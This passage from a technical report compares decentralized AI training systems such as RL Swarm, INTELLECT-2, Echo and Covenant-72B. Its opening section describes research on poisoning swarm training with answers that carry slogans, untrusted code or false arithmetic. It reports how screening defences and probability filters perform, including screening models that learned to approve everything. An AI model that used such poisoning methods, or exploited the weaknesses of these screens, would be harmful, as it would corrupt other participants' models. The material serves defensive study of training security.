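The underlying weakness is that GRPO gives each answer one score and applies it to every token. Suppose an answer to the baker's problem reaches 160 but has an advertising slogan in the middle. The checking program looks only at the format and the final number, so it gives the answer full marks. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the whole text, including the slogan. RL Swarm's nodes scored imported answers locally, but that doesn't prevent this problem because the score is correct. CodeZero's Evaluators also gave each solution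 a single score, so CodeZero probably had the same weakness.

### Two defences and their limits

Blagoev and colleagues proposed a check in which the receiving node runs each answer through its own model and rejects it if any token falls outside the model's 50 most likely tokens at that point. The check takes little compute, and it stopped both the irrelevant phrase and the untrusted code. It did not stop the false arithmetic, since a small model may well rank "5" among the 50 most likely continuations of "2 + 2 =". It also failed against long answers, because a model had generated them in the ordinary way.

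The check only makes sense if all nodes hold the same model, because otherwise an unlikely answer may just come from a different one. RL Swarm let participants choose their models and never synchronized the weights. The check also conflicts with SAPO's main promised benefit, which is that a node can pick up solutions it would hardly ever have found alone. A filter for unlikely text would discard many of those solutions.

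In their other defence, a separate language model screens each incoming answer, and any answer it judges unsound gets zero reward. A Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters stopped the phrase and the untrusted code completely, but long answers still got through. The false arithmetic spread for about 50 rounds before the honest models unlearned it.

Screening models of other sizes did not solve the problem, as Blagoev and colleagues found when they tested three on sample answers to math problems:

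| Screening model | Good answers accepted | False arithmetic accepted | Irrelevant phrase accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 83.2% | 7.4% | 38% |
| 14 billion parameters | 74.75% | 1.54% | 3.75% |
| 32 billion parameters | 96% | 1.23% | 37% |

The 14-billion-parameter model was the only one that reliably caught the phrase, but it also rejected a quarter of the good answers. Besides wasting data, these mistakes can make good solutions less likely, because training counts a rejected answer as wrong and steers away from it if others in its group pass.

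The other obstacle is the memory and computation that screening would require. At two bytes per weight, a 14-billion-parameter model takes up 28 gigabytes. That is more than an RTX 3090's memory can hold, and most of the 32 gigabytes that Gensyn asked for in a computer without a supported GPU. The model would also have to read every imported answer, while many nodes in the swarm were training models a small fraction of its size. Blagoev and colleagues tried having each node's own model do the screening, which would take much less memory and computation. The models soon learned to approve everything, because training rewarded them for accepting high-scoring answers but never for catching bad ones.

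Penalizing a model for drifting from its starting point, which SAPO does not do, gave little protection and slowed learning for honest participants. For long answers, Blagoev and colleagues recommend a length limit suited to the task. Such a limit should be easy to set for school math but is harder for problems where a good solution may need to be long.

All of these were laboratory tests on data-center GPUs. Blagoev and colleagues did not attack the live swarm or report that anyone else had. A malicious node there would have had to compete with thousands of others for a place in each training set, but the swarm's size was not much of a safeguard because one email address could register any number of nodes. The tests may also overstate how strong the defences are, since none of the attackers tried to get around them.

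## How does RL Swarm differ from Prime Intellect's and other decentralized training?

Most projects that train AI over the internet use many machines to produce one model. RL Swarm instead produces a separate model on each machine. The closest comparison is INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model that Prime Intellect released in May 2025, soon after RL Swarm appeared. Prime Intellect also used GRPO, automatic rewards and volunteers' computers. But the volunteers' computers only generated answers, and Prime Intellect did all the training on a GPU cluster it trusted.

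### How INTELLECT-2 trained one model

In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) started from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, and collected 285,000 tasks, about nine tenths of them math problems and the rest programming. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and a program had to pass every test to count as correct. The prompt also set a target number of thinking tokens, and the reward fell by 0.0003 for each token above or below it, so missing the target by 1,000 tokens reduced the reward by 0.3.

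Every training step needed 4,096 answers, 16 for each of 256 questions. A volunteer's machine (a worker) looked up which step was still short of answers, generated some with the newest weights it had, and uploaded them. Once enough answers had passed the checks, the trusted cluster updated the model and published new weights.

Jaghouar and colleagues report that the weights of the 32-billion-parameter model took up 62 gigabytes. Prime Intellect's Shardcast software cut the file into pieces and passed them through relay servers, so workers could start downloading before a relay had the whole file. Each worker then checked its copy against a checksum, a short fingerprint of the file, that the trainer had published. Sending the weights to all the workers took 14 minutes on average. In the earlier RL Swarm example, a node imports 64 kilobytes of answers, about a millionth as much data.

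Workers kept generating answers with old weights while waiting for new ones, so the trainer typically used answers that were two steps out of date. In a preliminary test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Jaghouar and colleagues found that delays of up to four steps did not slow learning. The trainer also used a shortcut similar to SAPO's, calculating each answer's probability with its own current weights instead of the older weights that had produced the answer. The resulting error should be much smaller than in RL Swarm, because the answers came from a version of the same model a couple of steps older, while in RL Swarm they may come from a different model altogether.

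This schedule kept the expensive GPUs busy. In the run with shorter answers, a full batch was ready about 22 minutes after the weights had gone out, which was about as long as a training step took. Generating answers used roughly four and a half times as much computation as training on them, so scattered machines could do most of the work. Prime Intellect increased generation's share by discarding any group of answers with identical rewards, which provide no training signal for GRPO, and having workers generate more until the batch was full.

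Large models were also unstable to train. GRPO's usual clipping does not limit how strongly an update penalizes a wrong answer if its tokens have become more likely since the step began, and a few such tokens can produce a very large update. Jaghouar and colleagues capped the ratio of new to old probability at 4, which made training much steadier, though their larger models still showed signs of instability. A bad update damages the whole project when everyone trains one model, whereas in RL Swarm it damages one node's model and anything its peers later learn from that node.

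### Checking strangers' work

A dishonest worker could save money by running a smaller model, cutting answers short or choosing easy questions. Prime Intellect's main defence was TOPLOC, in which the worker's software stores a fingerprint of the model's internal activations every 32 tokens as it generates text. A validator, a machine that Prime Intellect trusts, later runs the finished text through the correct model and compares the activations with the fingerprints. Checking is up to 100 times faster than generating because a model can process all the tokens of a finished text at once but must generate them one at a time. TOPLOC tolerates the small rounding differences between GPUs and slows the worker by about 1%.

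Validators made several other checks:

- **Endings:** an answer had to reach the length limit or stop at a point where the model gave stopping a probability above 0.1.
- **Word choice:** the probabilities of the chosen tokens had to look like those of text the model had written itself.
- **Questions:** a formula based on the worker's address, the training step and its number of submissions determined which questions it should have answered.

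If a file failed, Prime Intellect rejected it, penalized the worker and removed it from the pool.

Each RL Swarm node scored answers locally, checking whether they were right regardless of who or what had written them, while INTELLECT-2's validators mostly checked whether the right model had written them. INTELLECT-2's workers reported their own rewards, and the only check Jaghouar and colleagues describe on these is that they fell within set limits. A worker that ran the correct model but lied about its score might have gone undetected. An RL Swarm node would have caught the lie by scoring the answer again.

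INTELLECT-2 is better protected than RL Swarm against poisoned answers. Its validators can check for words that the model would rarely choose, because they have a record of which model should have written the text. This test doesn't suit a swarm of different models. However, INTELLECT-2's check is based on the overall pattern of probabilities, so it could miss a short phrase in a very long answer.

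Neither INTELLECT-2 nor RL Swarm proves that training took place. INTELLECT-2's contributors had to trust that Prime Intellect's cluster did the training. In RL Swarm, each participant trained a model on their own machine, so faking the training mainly harmed the person who faked it, apart from any leaderboard points they gained.

Gensyn's paper *Verde* (2025) also addresses this problem. It proposes giving the same machine-learning job to several providers and comparing their results. If the results differ, a referee finds the first operation on which the providers disagree and recomputes only that. The client gets the correct result as long as at least one provider is honest. An accompanying library, RepOps, keeps honest providers' results identical across different hardware. The remaining practical work included paying providers, making sure they don't collude, and writing a referee that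 can run as a smart contract. Such a referee is difficult to write because Ethereum's virtual machine has no built-in support for the kind of arithmetic models use.

Gensyn does not appear to have applied Verde to RL Swarm, which required no proof of training. Verde is poorly suited to it because Verde needs at least two machines doing the same job, while every node in a swarm trains its own model on its own mix of answers. Someone checking a node would have to repeat all of its training, for a model that probably matters only to its owner.

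### What INTELLECT-2 gained

More than 800 nodes contributed, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), an analysis from a research group that tracks trends in AI. The finished model was only slightly better than the one it started from:

| Benchmark | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition math) | 76.6 | 78.8 | +2.2 |
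| AIME 2025 (competition math) | 64.8 | 64.9 | +0.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 66.1 | 67.8 | +1.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 66.3 | 66.8 | +0.5 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 | −1.9 |

Each year's AIME set has 30 problems, so a gain of 2.2 points equals about two thirds of a problem. Jaghouar and colleagues give no margins of error, and the smallest differences could easily be chance. They note that QwQ-32B had already had extensive reinforcement learning, which left less room for improvement, and they attribute the drop on IFEval to training only on math and code. The model also did not learn to keep strictly to its thinking budget.

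Prime Intellect did not repeat the full run inside one data center, so it is unknown whether spreading it over the internet reduced quality. INTELLECT-2 is good evidence that strangers' machines can supply the answers for training a fairly large model, but weak evidence that the result is better. SAPO's 94% can't be compared with these benchmark scores because it measures rewards earned during training.

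### The two systems side by side

| | RL Swarm | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| What is trained | A separate model on each node | One shared model |
| Model size | Mostly 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, with some swarms offering up to 72 billion | 32 billion parameters |
| What crosses the network | Questions and answers, as text | Weights to the workers (62 GB each time), answers back |
| Who updates the weights | Every node, for its own model | A trusted central cluster |
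| How work is checked | The receiving node scores each answer | Validators check which model wrote the answers, and how |
| What a participant needs | 32 GB of memory or a supported NVIDIA GPU | Enough GPU memory to run a 32-billion-parameter model |
| What came out | As many models as there were nodes | One public model |

RL Swarm can accept weak and mismatched machines because its nodes don't have to hold the same model. A laptop can join or leave without receiving new weights, and no other node has to wait for the laptop's weights. INTELLECT-2's workers could also join or leave, but each had to load the same 62 gigabytes of weights. Jaghouar and colleagues say that consumer GPUs are enough, though at this precision a worker would need at least three RTX 3090s, which have 24 gigabytes each.

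For the same reason, RL Swarm does not pool its computing power. Machines that join a run like INTELLECT-2 give the shared model more answers to learn from, at least until the trainer can't keep up, whereas adding 1,000 machines to a swarm adds 1,000 models. Each node has a wider choice of answers but still has to learn from them on its own hardware. Gensyn promotes SAPO as a way to train faster with less computation per node, which helps each participant but doesn't produce one large model.

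Training also takes more memory than generating answers. Ordinary training methods need around 16 bytes per weight, compared with 2 for generation. A 24-gigabyte card can therefore train a model of at most about 1.5 billion weights, but it could generate answers with a model of perhaps 10 billion. Every participant in RL Swarm trains, so no model in a swarm can be larger than one participant's hardware can train. Prime Intellect had volunteers generate answers and did the training itself.

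Throughout INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect ran the trainer, the relays and the server that assigned work, and training could not have continued without them. An RL Swarm network can keep going without Gensyn, as long as somebody is willing to run it.

### Echo and Covenant-72B

Gradient, another company working on decentralized AI, also separates answering from training. *Echo* (Xiao, Gan and colleagues, 2025) generated answers on three RTX 5090 gaming cards and three Mac computers, and trained on four A100 data-center GPUs. Its software can split a model's layers among several devices, so no single device has to hold the whole model. On three tasks, Echo trained models of 4 to 32 billion parameters about as well as a conventional system with eight A100s. This is expected, because the tests refreshed the weights before every batch of answers, which kept the training procedure essentially unchanged.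 The tests used only six answering machines and did not address dishonest participants.

Gradient's follow-up, *ECHO-2* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026), lets machines generate answers with older weights than the trainer's and calculates how many machines are needed to keep the trainer busy. If a training step takes 20 minutes, the trainer sends out weights every two steps, and delivery takes 15 minutes, the machines have 25 minutes to generate two steps' worth of answers. With an 8-billion-parameter model and cheap rented gaming cards, the method cut the estimated cost of reaching a given accuracy by 33% to 36%. With QwQ-32B, it saved only 4.6% compared with Prime Intellect's software on data-center GPUs. Letting answers lag by up to six steps did little harm, but a limit of 11 could make training diverge. *ECHO-2* describes INTELLECT-2 as having decentralized both training and answer generation,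 but Prime Intellect says the training ran on a trusted cluster. Echo and INTELLECT-2 are therefore more alike than *ECHO-2* suggests, and both differ from RL Swarm.

Covenant-72B is a more ambitious attempt to pool computing power, because participants across the internet jointly updated one model. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues describe in *Covenant-72B* (2026) how they pre-trained it from scratch on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Each participant trained a copy for 30 steps, about 20 minutes, and then shared a summary of how its weights had changed. To shrink this summary, the software kept only the 64 largest changes in every block of 4,096. Each took 2 bits for its rounded value and 12 for its position, so a block needed 64 × 14 = 896 bits instead of 4,096 × 32 = 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. Sharing took only 70 seconds per round. A validator tested whether a participant's changes improved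 the model's predictions. To help expose copying, it also tested whether they helped more on the data assigned to that participant than on other data.

Anyone could join without approval, but the organizers expected each participant to have at least eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs, far more hardware than hobbyists have. An average of 17 participants contributed to each round, and at least 70 contributed over the whole run. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, slightly ahead of the 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which had trained on nearly twice as much text. It scored lower than LLaMA-2 on several other tests, and LLaMA-2 dates from 2023. Still, Lidin and colleagues showed that a run open to anyone can train a single large model if the participants have data-center hardware.

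### Prime Intellect returns to one cluster

Prime Intellect trained its next major model, INTELLECT-3, in the conventional way, spending two months on a cluster of 512 H200 GPUs with fast InfiniBand connections (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025, *INTELLECT-3*). The model has 106 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active for any one token, and builds on a base model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It scored 88.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 82.0% for Z.ai's own post-trained version of the same base. This margin is much larger than INTELLECT-2's, but it does not show how much the cluster helped, because the starting model, data and training recipe had also changed.

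The software still generates answers and trains on separate GPUs, as INTELLECT-2's did, but the connection between them is faster. Senghaas and colleagues replaced the model's weights while it was partway through an answer, and without this each step took more than twice as long. INTELLECT-3 takes up 212 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Sending it at INTELLECT-2's average broadcast speed, about 590 megabits per second, would take 48 minutes, roughly twice the 25 minutes that a training step took. Allowing longer delays or compressing the weights might have made a run over the internet possible, but using a cluster avoided the problem.

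In 2026 Prime Intellect has also worked on AI agents and the cloud services they run on. Thomas, Müller and Karten (2026) report in *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* that the company's coding agent coordinated more than 2,000 agents to rewrite its own software in two weeks. They also call this group a swarm, but it ran on Prime Intellect's own services, not on volunteers' machines.

### How small these runs are

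At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest pre-training runs over the internet had used 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, about a thousandth of what frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4 had used. Covenant-72B stayed within that range, at about 4.8 × 10²³ operations by the common estimate of six per parameter per token (6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion).

The computation used in decentralized training runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier training. If both rates held, the gap would close in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that decentralized projects can gather enough machines to catch up this decade. The largest precedent is Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins. At its peak, it had enough computing power for a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, similar to GPT-4 but well short of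 the current frontier. Some proposals for regulating AI rely on this gap, because governments can find a few huge data centers much more easily than thousands of scattered machines.

RL Swarm hardly belongs on this scale, since its nodes don't train a single shared model. In the best SAPO experiment, each node trained on 64 answers in each of 2,000 rounds. If an answer averaged 500 tokens, training a node's half-billion-parameter model took roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, about one two-millionth of what Covenant-72B needed. Post-training needs much less computation than pre-training, but even a thousand such nodes together would have used less than a thousandth of Covenant-72B's computation.
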